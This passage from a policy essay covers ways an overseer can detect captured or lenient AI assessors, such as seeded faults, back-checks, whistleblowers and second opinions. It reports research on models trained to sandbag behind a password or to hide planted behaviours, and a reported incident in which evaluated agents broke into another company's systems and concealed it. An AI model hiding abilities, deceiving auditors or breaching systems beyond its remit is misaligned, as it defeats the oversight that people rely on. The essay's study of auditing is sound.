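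The plants also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as 28%. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the worst polluters. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Truthful audits of AI models would probably change developers' behaviour only if the regulator was willing to act on them.

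The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got the whole package and there were too few plants to test each part separately. The parts also depend on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have brought auditors business despite the back-checks. If nobody had checked their work, auditors could have taken a higher fee without doing better audits. If they had been assigned at random but paid less than an audit cost, they would still have invented readings. The accuracy bonus may have helped, since the pollution that auditors reported jumped when it began, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. A government that copied only the cheapest part of the package might not get the same result.

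Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They warn that the effect might fade if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors. In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state, using software that gives neither officials nor auditors a say in who audits whom. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the new guidelines also required someone to double-check the auditors' work.

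National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment. But another clause lets a project's owner assign an audit, and Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can hire auditors to check their own compliance. If companies could use those audits in place of the randomly assigned ones, they would again be choosing their own auditors.

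### Random assignment and rotation

To assign AI assessors at random, an overseer would keep a list of qualified organisations and remove any with ties to the developer being assessed. It would then draw one in public and pay it a fixed fee from a fund that all developers pay into. The developer could object over a conflict of interest or a security risk, but if the objection succeeded, the overseer would draw again rather than let the developer choose. Some bills before Congress would let the government assign assessors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between the industry and auditing, in either direction.

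Random assignment also makes assessors easier to compare. If developers choose their own assessors, a lenient assessor might attract the riskiest models, or a careful developer might prefer a strict assessor. Random assignment gives each assessor a similar mix of models over time. If one assessor then passes 95% of models and the others pass 70%, an overseer has reason to suspect that the first is more lenient, even without understanding the reports.

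Under rotation, a different inspector takes over on a fixed date. This limits how close an inspector can get to a company, and each new inspector may discover what the last one ignored. But Gujarat's old three-year limit didn't prevent false reports, probably because plants could replace one obliging auditor with another. Rotation also wastes what the previous inspector learned about the company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex work, where an auditor needs time to learn how a client operates. AI assessment is probably like this, since an assessor may need weeks to learn a developer's systems.

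### Federal and state bank examiners

American bank supervision provides a large test of rotation. Under rules that followed a 1994 law, federal and state examiners took turns examining healthy state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. Each examination ended in a rating from 1 (few concerns) to 5 (extreme concern). *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010.

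Federal examiners were nearly twice as likely as state examiners to downgrade a bank. They made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal decisions. The gap was widest in the rating for management, which leaves the most room for judgement. The examiners took turns on a fixed schedule, so federal examiners could not have chosen to visit when banks were doing badly.

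The banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits when federal examiners were in charge, and some of these changes began in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived. AI developers could prepare for a strict assessor in the same way, so an overseer who rotates assessors should keep the order secret or draw it by lot.

The gap shows that one group was more lenient than the other, but not which was right. In a letter about an early draft, the association of state bank supervisors, CSBS (2012), rejected the idea that "a harsher rating must be correct". It also argued that the ratings were not independent, because state and federal examiners shared information and often agreed on ratings. This cooperation makes it harder to tell whose judgement a rating reflects, but it would probably narrow a gap rather than create one.

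Agarwal and colleagues therefore checked what happened to the banks later. A bank was about 40% more likely to get into severe trouble if the gap between its past federal and state ratings was one standard deviation wider. This is only limited support for the federal examiners, because the researchers counted a bank as being in trouble when its rating fell to 4 or 5, and strict examiners helped to produce those ratings. Actual bank failures are better evidence, and they were more common in states with wider gaps. But a weak local economy could have caused both the failures and the leniency, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect.

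Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues also changed their explanation of the leniency. In the abstract of an earlier draft (2012), they said that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states. By the following year, they had found no support for corruption or the revolving door as a cause. States whose examiners more often moved to jobs in finance were less lenient. Leniency was greater where unemployment was high and where the state spent less on training. Local officials may therefore have been lenient to protect jobs and lending, or missed problems for lack of skill. Neither cause amounts to capture by itself. A similar gap between two AI inspectors would give an overseer reason to investigate, and the overseer should look at training and political pressure as well as ties to developers.

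### Two blind assessments of the same model

The bank researchers and their critics agreed that the ideal test would have both examiners assess the same bank at the same time and independently. That is hard to arrange with a bank, which changes daily and has to deal with both sets of examiners, but an AI model can be copied exactly. The procedure would be:

1. The overseer stores one version of the model and gives two assessors the same access, deadline and list of questions.
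2. Neither assessor knows who the other is or, if possible, that there is another. This is easier to keep secret if the regulator runs the model on its own computers, because a developer that hosts both assessors could tip them off.
3. Each assessor deposits its findings with the audit office before anyone compares them.
4. The overseer asks both to explain any difference in writing and takes to a third specialist only the differences that remain.

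The amount of overlap also indicates how much both assessors missed. Suppose assessor A finds 12 faults and assessor B finds 10, and six of them are the same. B found half of A's faults, so B probably finds about half of all the faults there are, which suggests a total of about 20:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the two assessors found 16 different faults, so perhaps four remain undiscovered. This is probably an underestimate, because both assessors will find the easiest faults, making their findings overlap more than chance would predict. If both were captured and suppressed the same embarrassing faults, their reports would match and the low estimate would be falsely reassuring. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when the assessors have different funders and different reasons to be biased, as a university laboratory and another government's institute would.

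### Seeded faults

A seeded fault is a defect that the overseer plants to see whether an inspector finds and reports it. Airports do this with software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for seeding faults, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the worker reports the change. They thought back-checks were a good substitute in Gujarat because pollution varies unpredictably on its own.

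For an AI assessor, the test could work as follows:

1. A team of specialists makes copies of a model, plants a known fault in some and leaves others clean. It seals a list of the faults and deposits it with the audit office.
2. The overseer mixes the copies into the assessor's ordinary work. Assessors know that such tests happen, but not when.
3. The assessor reports as usual.
4. The audit office opens the list and counts the faults that the assessor reported and the clean copies that it wrongly flagged.
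5. The team destroys the altered copies, and the overseer corrects the record so that nobody restricts a real model because of a planted fault.

Without the clean copies, an assessor could pass by flagging everything. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) therefore recommends reporting an auditor's rate of false flags alongside any figure for what it can detect.

In an invented example, a sound assessor reports 80% of planted faults and a captured one reports 40%. The overseer plants ten faults and raises an alarm if the assessor reports five or fewer. If p is the chance of reporting each fault, the chance of exactly k reports is:

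P(k) = [10! / (k! × (10 − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k)

Adding this up for k from 0 to 5 gives the chance of an alarm. For the sound assessor (p = 0.8) it is about 3%, and for the captured one (p = 0.4) about 83%. The number of faults makes a large difference:

| Faults planted | Alarm if the assessor reports | False alarms | Captured assessors detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 or fewer | 6% | 68% |
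| 10 | 5 or fewer | 3% | 83% |
| 20 | 12 or fewer | 3% | 98% |

These figures assume that finding one fault doesn't affect the chance of finding another. If the ten faults instead fell into two groups of five, and an assessor found either all or none of each group, a sound assessor would set off the alarm 36% of the time. The test therefore works much better if the ten faults are all of different kinds.

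### Telling capture from incompetence

An incompetent assessor would also set off the alarm. To tell the difference, the overseer can plant some faults that would be costly for the developer, such as a dangerous ability that would delay a release, and some that the developer could fix in an afternoon. In the same invented example, with ten of each:

| Assessor | Costly faults reported | Cheap faults reported |
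|---|---|---|
| Sound | 8 | 8 |
| Incompetent | 4 | 4 |
| Captured | 4 | 8 |

The gap between the columns is the sign of capture, but chance can also produce a gap. If an unbiased assessor reported 12 of the 20 faults, four or fewer of those 12 would be costly ones about 8% of the time. With twice as many faults and the same proportions reported (8 of 20 costly faults and 16 of 20 cheap ones), that probability would fall to about 1%.

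The two sets of faults must also be equally hard to find. Dangerous abilities may be better hidden than paperwork errors, so an honest but mediocre assessor could miss more of them. One solution is to plant the same fault in two models, one that the developer is about to release and one that it has already shelved. Another is to try both sets first on specialists with no ties to any developer.

The comparison won't catch every captured assessor. Gujarat's auditors seem to have skipped many measurements, even at plants with nothing to hide. An AI assessor whose clients only wanted a certificate might also do very little testing, and so miss cheap and costly faults alike. It would look incompetent, even though the cause was its dependence on those clients. The overseer could then do what the Gujarat researchers did and check whether the same assessor did better work when someone other than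 the client chose and paid it.

### Who would plant the faults in AI models?

A minister without specialists would have to hire somebody to plant the faults, who could tip off the assessor or plant faults that don't work. The minister could reduce the risk of a tip-off by hiring two teams that don't know about each other. If an assessor caught nearly all of one team's faults but few of the other's, and independent specialists found both sets equally hard to detect, a leak would be one possible reason.

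The minister can also require proof that a fault is real. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind exercise, run at the UK AI Security Institute with partners, in which one team trained some models to hide their abilities unless the user typed a password. A hidden ability counted only if the password raised the model's score by at least ten percentage points on one of the tests. A clerk could check a rule like that by comparing the model's scores with and without the password.

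Making the test look like ordinary work is harder. If a seeded model arrived by an unusual route, a captured assessor might recognise it as a test, report the fault and go on hiding real ones. The overseer would need the developer's help to send the model by the normal route, and the developer might warn the assessor. Instead of altering a model, a few trusted people at the developer could agree to put a false document in the evidence file, such as a safety test dated before the model existed. A minister could understand that fault without help, but it would test only how carefully the assessor reads the file.

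### What blind auditing exercises have found

Researchers have already built models with planted flaws to test how well auditors detect them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models in *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI auditor then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

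The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. But success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. With the best tool, the auditor identified the behaviour more than 80% of the time in models that had learned it from documents describing it, but the tool helped much less in models that had learned it from examples. An assessor's score therefore means little unless the overseer knows how an honest assessor would do on the same faults. The figures are also generous, because the auditor could make ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones.

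Human experts did not do well either. In the exercise by Taylor and colleagues, one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities. The other three were honest but behaved oddly in ways meant to confuse the auditors. The auditors spent 160 hours on the models and classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one underperforming model and wrongly classified all three honest ones as underperforming. After another 80 hours, in which they could also retrain the models, they classified two correctly.

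One team and a handful of models are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the models' builders were trying hard to fool the auditors. But these auditors were not captured, and an overseer who expected a sound assessor to report 80% of faults might have accused them of hiding something. Suppose a sound assessor reports only 50% of faults and a captured one reports 25%. If the test has ten faults and the overseer raises an alarm at three or fewer reported, the chance of wrongly flagging a sound assessor rises to 17% and the chance of catching a captured one falls to 78%. The overseer would need about 30 faults, with an alarm at ten or fewer reported, to cut the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and would then catch a captured assessor 89% of the time.

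A better solution is to plant easier faults. The overseer is testing the assessor's honesty rather than its skill, so the most useful fault is one that any competent assessor would find and that the developer would hate to see reported. In the researchers' practice round with simpler models, basic methods mostly worked, although the auditors still missed one underperforming model. A fault that is too obvious would look like a test, so the overseer should first try a range of faults on independent specialists.

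The AuditBench models could provide the first seeded faults. But they are public, so assessors can study them in advance and would soon recognise them. Anthropic staff also worked on both projects, so an overseer testing an assessor of Anthropic's models should have someone outside Anthropic plant new faults.

### Too few developers and assessors

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms. The bank study covered a large part of the American banking industry over 15 years. In AI, by contrast, half a dozen leading developers might release a dozen major models a year in total, and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum do not all do the same kind of work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes auditors as fragmented and concentrated in well-resourced places. If only three assessors were qualified to test for biological risks and one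 had a conflict of interest, a random draw would have only two to choose from.

Back-checks are the method least weakened by a small number of assessments. An overseer that re-checked a fifth of 12 assessments a year would look at only two or three, but if each assessment contained 200 tests, it could re-check 40 in every one. Random assignment would still stop a developer from choosing its assessor, but with so few assessments it could take years to show which assessor was lenient. Duflo and colleagues note that a concentrated market can also help keep auditors honest, because an auditor with a well-known name has more to lose from a bad report. They add that in the United States even very concentrated audit markets have not kept reporting reliably honest without regulatory oversight, and the credit rating agencies are an example.

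### Scoring assessments against later incidents

An overseer can also check whose assessments turn out to be right over time. This works best if assessors have to make predictions that events can prove wrong. For example, an assessor would give the probability that outsiders will publish a way around a model's safeguards within 90 days, rather than call the safeguards "robust". To score each assessor, the overseer would square the difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and average the results, with lower scores being better.

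Suppose two assessors make this prediction for the same ten models, and outsiders get around the safeguards of three. An assessor who said 10% every time scores:

(3 × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.25

An assessor who said 30% every time would score 0.21. Ten predictions are too few to distinguish bad judgement from bad luck, but an assessor who persistently predicts too little trouble, especially for one developer, should be asked to explain why.

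Later incidents are an imperfect measure of an assessor's work. The Center for Democracy and Technology points out that it is hard to foresee how people will use or misuse an AI system, so an honest assessor will sometimes be surprised. The overseer would have to score minor failures, whose causes may differ from those of a catastrophe. Developers also learn of many incidents before anyone else, as OpenAI did with the Medicare portal, and a developer that kept quiet about them would make its assessor look better.

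A good warning can also prevent the incident it predicts. If an assessor predicts a 60% chance that outsiders will get around a model's safeguards and the developer then strengthens them, the prediction looks too pessimistic. Scoring it as a mistake would favour assessors whose warnings nobody acts on, so the overseer should leave any prediction that led to a fix out of the scores, or have someone test the original version.

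## How to use whistleblowers, rivals and second opinions

An inspector's colleagues may already know whether an inspection was honest, and campaigners, the developer's competitors and testers in other countries have the skill and a motive to find out. An overseer can question all of them without planting any faults, but any of them may be mistaken or have something to gain.

### What whistleblowers can see

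A developer's employee can reveal that the company hid a bad test result from the regulator. That is evidence of deception, which the Boeing case showed is different from capture. Only the regulator's staff see capture directly. They can reveal that a manager dropped a test after a call from the developer, or softened a finding without new evidence.

Testimony from inside both the company and the regulator is stronger than testimony from either alone. If an engineer can prove that she told the regulator about a dangerous flaw in March, and an official can prove that a manager cut it from the report in April, the regulator can no longer credibly claim that it didn't know.

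### The New York Fed and Goldman Sachs

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why it had failed to see the financial crisis coming. ProPublica reports that Dudley gave Beim unlimited access on condition that the results stayed secret.

Beim interviewed dozens of employees. He found that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, and that managers watered down findings to reach a consensus. Some staff thought supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks". One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to take that remark out, and he refused. He says Dudley thanked him for the report and never mentioned it to him again.

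Beim had recommended hiring expert examiners who would speak up. One of the examiners the New York Fed hired was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had spent more than 13 years helping banks follow rules. She joined in October 2011, worked inside Goldman Sachs and was fired after seven months. By then she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings.

Some of the recordings concern a deal in which the Spanish bank Santander paid Goldman to hold shares for a few years, which made Santander look better capitalised. Michael Silva, the senior New York Fed official at Goldman, put the fee at $40 million and told his team the deal was "legal but shady". After a meeting with Goldman, one examiner worried that tough questions might discourage the bank from disclosing such deals, although the law already required it to answer. The recordings also contain an innocent explanation for the team's caution.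 Silva said the New York Fed's general counsel had warned him against asserting powers the New York Fed didn't have.

Segarra's main task was to find out whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She concluded that it had none that met the Fed's guidance, and she and another examiner say that specialists stationed at other banks agreed. Then a colleague pointed out a section on conflicts in Goldman's published code of conduct, and Silva pressed her to change her conclusion. She replied that her superiors could overrule her once she had submitted her conclusion, and a week later Silva fired her.

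The New York Fed said it had dismissed Segarra "entirely on performance grounds", and it rejected the allegations about its supervision. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest, and that Segarra had interviewed for jobs there without success. Some colleagues had complained that she was abrasive, while another former examiner thought her questions were embarrassingly direct but necessary. Segarra had also chosen what to record. The radio version of the story, This American Life's *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra*, presents it as a dispute between an employee and her bosses.

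The evidence for deference is stronger than the evidence for capture, because nothing in ProPublica's account shows that Goldman cultivated the deference or asked for Segarra's dismissal. But a non-expert could have investigated much of the dispute. The Fed's guidance called for a policy that covered the whole bank and explained how to assess, monitor and report conflicts of interest. An overseer could have compared those requirements with Goldman's code of conduct, or asked outsiders to do it. ProPublica asked two former examiners, and both thought the code fell short.

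Silva tried to change the conclusion before Segarra submitted it, so without her recordings an overseer might never have learned of the disagreement. An AI regulator should let testers file their own findings and require any manager who overrules a finding to give a signed, written reason. It should also have to send the overseer any internal review of its culture. Almost nobody noticed Beim's report when a commission on the financial crisis released it in 2011 along with hundreds of other documents.

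### The departures of 2026 and what the law protects

Euronews (2026) reported in February that employees were leaving AI companies over concerns about the companies' practices. Mrinank Sharma, a former safety researcher at Anthropic, warned in an open letter that "the world is in peril" from AI and other crises. Zoe Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that she had "deep reservations" about the company's strategy. By September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations were citing "multiple whistleblower accounts" in a letter asking the Senate for binding safety standards.

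General warnings like Sharma's and Hitzig's may help an overseer decide where to look, but they reveal little about a regulator. The overseer can ask former employees for specifics, such as which test result worries them, when the company learned of it and whether anybody told the regulator. It isn't very reassuring if few people come forward, because departing staff may own shares in the company or have signed confidentiality agreements. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the vested shares of people who refused to promise not to criticise it. The company dropped the terms and said it had never cancelled anyone's shares under them.

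A whistleblower's legal protection depends largely on who the employer is.

| Whistleblower | Main protection | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at a developer in California | SB 53 bans retaliation for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to state or federal authorities, or to certain colleagues | It covers only staff who handle critical safety risks, and it doesn't cover talking to journalists |
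| Staff at a developer in the EU | The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act | The AI Office's own officials come under separate staff rules |
| Testers at the US Commerce Department's AI centre | The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority or a specific danger to public safety | A lenient but lawful policy decision may not count |
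| Staff at the National Security Agency | Separate rules for intelligence agencies, with approved channels for reports | Staff cannot take classified evidence to the public |
| Staff of an American private regulator or assessor | General employment law and their contracts | The protections for federal employees do not normally apply |

Segarra's lawsuit shows how easily gaps in the law can leave a whistleblower unprotected. A judge dismissed it without deciding who was right, because the facts didn't fit the statute she sued under. In Congress, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft, includes a section to protect AI whistleblowers from retaliation. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories also want Congress to consider such protections, but left them out of their minimum requirements.

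Without waiting for Congress, a minister can let the regulator's staff take concerns straight to the audit office rather than through their managers, and can write the same right into a private regulator's licence. The audit office should ask for documents and look for a second witness, because a whistleblower may have misunderstood a decision or resent a boss. It should also protect people whose honest reports turn out to be wrong, or their colleagues will wait until they are certain before reporting.

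### Giving a public interest group a seat

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), pointed out a dilemma for anyone who wants to prevent capture. Inspectors who deal with the same company for years can win its cooperation, but the same closeness makes it easier for the company to win them over. Their solution, tripartism, gives a public interest group three rights:

- It sees all the information that the regulator has.
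- It sits at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate.
- It can sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

In AI, a consumer group's specialist would read the full test report and attend the meeting about how to fix a flaw. If the regulator then failed to act, the group could go to court. This would give the group much more power than a right to comment, because a developer would have to persuade both the regulator and the group to keep a flaw secret. Where testing is voluntary, there may be no legal duty for a court to enforce, so the group would need a right to publish its disagreement instead.

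In the earlier invented example, officials would gain from hiding a flaw unless the chance of exposure reached 25%. Suppose the minister's staff would expose a concealment 10% of the time, and the group, working separately, would do so 20% of the time. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is then high enough:

1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 28%

The group can be captured too. A developer could offer it donations, jobs or invitations to meetings with ministers. The developer could also give way on a rule the group cares about in return for silence on another. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows inside nonprofit organisations, and that much philanthropic money in this field comes from the same handful of companies. The fellows could give campaigners badly needed expertise, but they might make some groups slower to criticise Anthropic.

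Donors' shareholdings are another complication. Dustin Moskovitz finances Coefficient Giving, a large AI safety funder. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, he moved a stake in Anthropic reportedly worth about $500 million to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer profits personally from that stake, but as long as the charity keeps the shares, it will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

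Ayres and Braithwaite's answer was to let rival groups compete for the group's seat. A government might have registered public interest groups elect the holder every two years, and publish how the holder had used its powers. If the holder had stayed silent about a flaw that later came to light, a rival could campaign on that record. The vote would need rules against newly created groups, or a developer could pack it as the steel companies packed a meeting to keep out plastic conduit. Competition would also achieve little if every candidate had the same donors.

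Developers may fear that a campaign group will leak trade secrets or instructions for an attack. The government can partly address this fear by limiting access to one or two named people who have security clearance and face penalties for leaks. Those people would still have to be free to tell the group that the regulator had failed to act, even if they could not explain the flaw.

### When rivals expose each other

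A competing developer has more expertise than most campaign groups. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's public models. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy. Both companies had agreed to the exercise, so it is weak evidence of what a developer would do if it found something a competitor wanted to hide.

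A developer that finds a flaw in a competitor's model has to consider whether its own model has the same one. In an invented example, exposing the flaw would bring it $50 million in new business if its own model were clean, but would cost it $200 million if its own model were affected. If q is the probability that the flaw is shared, the developer gains on average from speaking up only when:

(1 − q) × 50 > q × 200

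This is true only if q is below 20%. Developers use similar training methods, so q could easily be higher for a serious flaw. Rivals are therefore more likely to complain that a regulator excused one company from a test than that the test is too easy for everyone. Similarly, competition among Nasdaq dealers didn't expose their avoidance of quotes in odd eighths.

An AI law could make reporting more worthwhile by reducing the penalty for the first developer to report a flaw that the industry shares, much as competition authorities grant immunity to the first member of a cartel that confesses. If that cut the loss in the example from $200 million to $50 million, reporting would pay whenever q was below 50%. The developer would still have to fix its own model, because otherwise the rule would reward it for reporting a problem it had left in place.

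A minister can also question developers separately and in confidence, asking each to name the regulator's least demanding test and any exemption a competitor received. If three companies independently name the same test, the minister has good reason to ask specialists about it. A complaint from a single rival may be an attempt to delay a product, so the minister should treat it as a tip until someone without a stake has checked it.

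### Choosing between experts

A minister who collects complaints and reviews will eventually face two experts who disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proposed that a layperson judge which is more credible by looking at their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* recommends that policymakers ask similar questions. These questions allow a non-expert to decide which expert to believe without being able to assess the technical claims directly.

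A September report from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body created by the UN General Assembly, shows how this would work. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives the panel's findings on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

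Suppose one adviser tells the minister that the panel is right to worry about training. Another says that OpenAI's only failure was weak security, so tighter security would be enough.

The minister cannot assess the technical arguments but can watch how each adviser responds to the other's best point. The security adviser should be able to explain why the agents tried the door at all. The training adviser should be able to say which evidence shows that the agents had a goal of their own, rather than that they were recklessly trying to finish their assigned task. An adviser who keeps changing the subject loses some credibility. Because this test favours good debaters, an exchange of written answers is a better basis for judgement than a single meeting.

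Credentials show that someone is competent, but often in a field slightly different from the one in question. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks. That qualifies him to explain how training could produce unwanted goals, but the minister would want a security engineer to judge whether OpenAI's test environment met normal security standards.

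Track records are more useful if the experts have made predictions that a layperson can check. Goldman's example is an eclipse, which anyone can see on the predicted day, though few can follow the astronomer's calculations. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members only in February, so they have little record as a group. The minister could ask both advisers how likely it is that an agent will break out of a properly secured test within a year, using an agreed definition of "properly secured". The answers won't settle this dispute, but checking them after a year will help the minister judge the advisers in the next one.

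### Why agreement can count for little

Agreement seems the easiest of Goldman's criteria to use, since anybody can count how many experts agree. Goldman warned that the count may be weak evidence if the experts aren't independent, as when followers repeat whatever their leader believes.

Suppose a minister thinks a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. In this invented example, a competent expert calls a safe model safe 80% of the time and wrongly calls an unsafe one safe 30% of the time. One favourable opinion raises the probability that the model is safe to 73%:

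0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 73%

Three independent favourable opinions raise the minister's estimate to 95%. Suppose instead that all three experts work for the same employer, and there is a 20% chance that it will push them all to call the model safe regardless of the evidence. Otherwise they judge independently. The probability that all three say "safe" is then 61% for a safe model (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8³) and 22% for an unsafe one (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3³). Their agreement raises the minister's estimate only to 73%, about the same as one independent opinion would.

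A shared funder or a shared source of data could have the same effect. This can happen even when the experts are honest, because a funder may have chosen people who already agreed with it. But a report of a serious fault is more credible when it comes from an expert the developer pays.

Some philosophers think Goldman dismissed followers too quickly. In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that his formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. For example, a follower who chose carefully whom to follow may add some information. A minister should therefore give non-independent opinions less weight but not ignore them, and should ask what each expert examined personally.

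The UN panel's 40 members do not provide 40 independent opinions either, because people who read the same company's figures can all make the same mistake. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, noticed that the panel warned against relying on developers' assessments of their own models but based many of its claims about AI's abilities on evidence from developers. The panel noted in its first report, in July, that "no member endorses every point", but Tucker and colleagues criticised the report for presenting a consensus where readers needed to see the disagreements.

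### Interests on the UN panel

Tucker and colleagues also looked at who funds the panel. The July report listed the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from technology. It did not give amounts or conditions, or include declarations of the panel members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence of capture. They also had connections to declare. Dignum, a co-author, had sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the site that published their article has received Omidyar money.

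On 25 September, four days after the panel announced its findings on OpenAI's agents, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts". The United Nations' *FAQ*, a general account of its safeguards that predates the article, states that members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, and that the UN neither directs the panel's scientific work nor reviews its findings. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) adds that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal.

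These accounts are compatible. A system that checks for conflicts will find some, so acknowledged conflicts could mean the system worked. But a minister who can't see the declarations can't tell which members had a conflict or whether they stepped aside. Any bias could also run in either direction, as with the assessors' donors, and the September findings were unflattering to OpenAI.

Other scientific bodies vary in how much they disclose about their experts' interests, as Tucker and colleagues describe. The European Medicines Agency publishes a searchable database of its experts' declarations. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps individual declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. A plenary of all member states also sets the IPCC's rules on conflicts of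 interest, whereas governments created the AI panel without settling how it would write its rules, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

*The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, from the Irish civil liberties group ICCL, takes a stricter view of the EU's separate panel of AI experts. It argues that developers have spent so much on think tanks and universities that the European Commission cannot manage conflicts of interest and must avoid them. The Commission did bar candidates who worked for AI providers or had contracts with them. Banning every indirect tie as well would exclude many of the people who know the subject best, though perhaps fewer than people often assume, since over 2,600 people applied for the 40 seats on the UN's panel. A reasonable compromise is to bar direct ties to developers, publish the rest and keep members from drafting any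 passage in which they have an interest.

### Asking a foreign institute

A government institute in another country can offer a second opinion from people who don't depend on the same minister, budget or career ladder as the domestic regulator. The two bodies could each assess the same model without seeing the other's results. It would also help, and be simpler, if the overseer asked the foreign institute for its results on a model and compared them with the regulator's.

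A foreign institute usually needs the developer's consent to test a model before release, and the British institute was reportedly not going to get early access to the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. After release, a foreign institute can test a model through an ordinary customer account. A British official quoted in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* describes the British institute's work as covering both stages. An ordinary account doesn't let testers remove a model's safeguards or see models that stay inside the company, but it would be enough to check a domestic regulator's claim that the safeguards are hard to get around. The EU AI Office could go further because it can demand access.

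A second opinion may be less independent than it looks. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Joint tests let them pool scarce specialists, but if both teams used the same flawed method, they would reach the same wrong answer. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have the American centre work with foreign counterparts on compatible testing standards. Common tests make results easier to compare but can repeat the same errors, so institutes could run some common tests and some of their own.

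The same experts may also advise several governments. Kahl notes that Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, sits on the EU's scientific panel, co-chairs the UN's and leads the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute. Kahl does not accuse him of anything and thinks governments are right to consult him. But if British, EU, Canadian and UN bodies all give a minister the same warning, the minister may be hearing partly from one person. Asking each body which tests its own staff ran would show how much of the agreement rests on new evidence.

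Foreign governments also have interests. A government that backs a domestic AI company might exaggerate a foreign competitor's faults, and a close ally might play down a finding that would embarrass a friend. A foreign government's assessment therefore deserves most weight when it goes against that government's interest, for example if the British institute reported a serious fault in a model that British ministers had just agreed to buy. According to Brookings, participants at talks this year generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators in addition to the government institutes.

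If a foreign institute reports three serious faults in a model and the domestic regulator found none, the minister should first check that both tested the same version with the same access. If they did, the minister should ask whether the domestic regulator ever planned the tests that found the faults. It may not have thought of them, or may have lacked the staff to run them. If it planned them and then dropped them, the minister should find out who asked for that and when.

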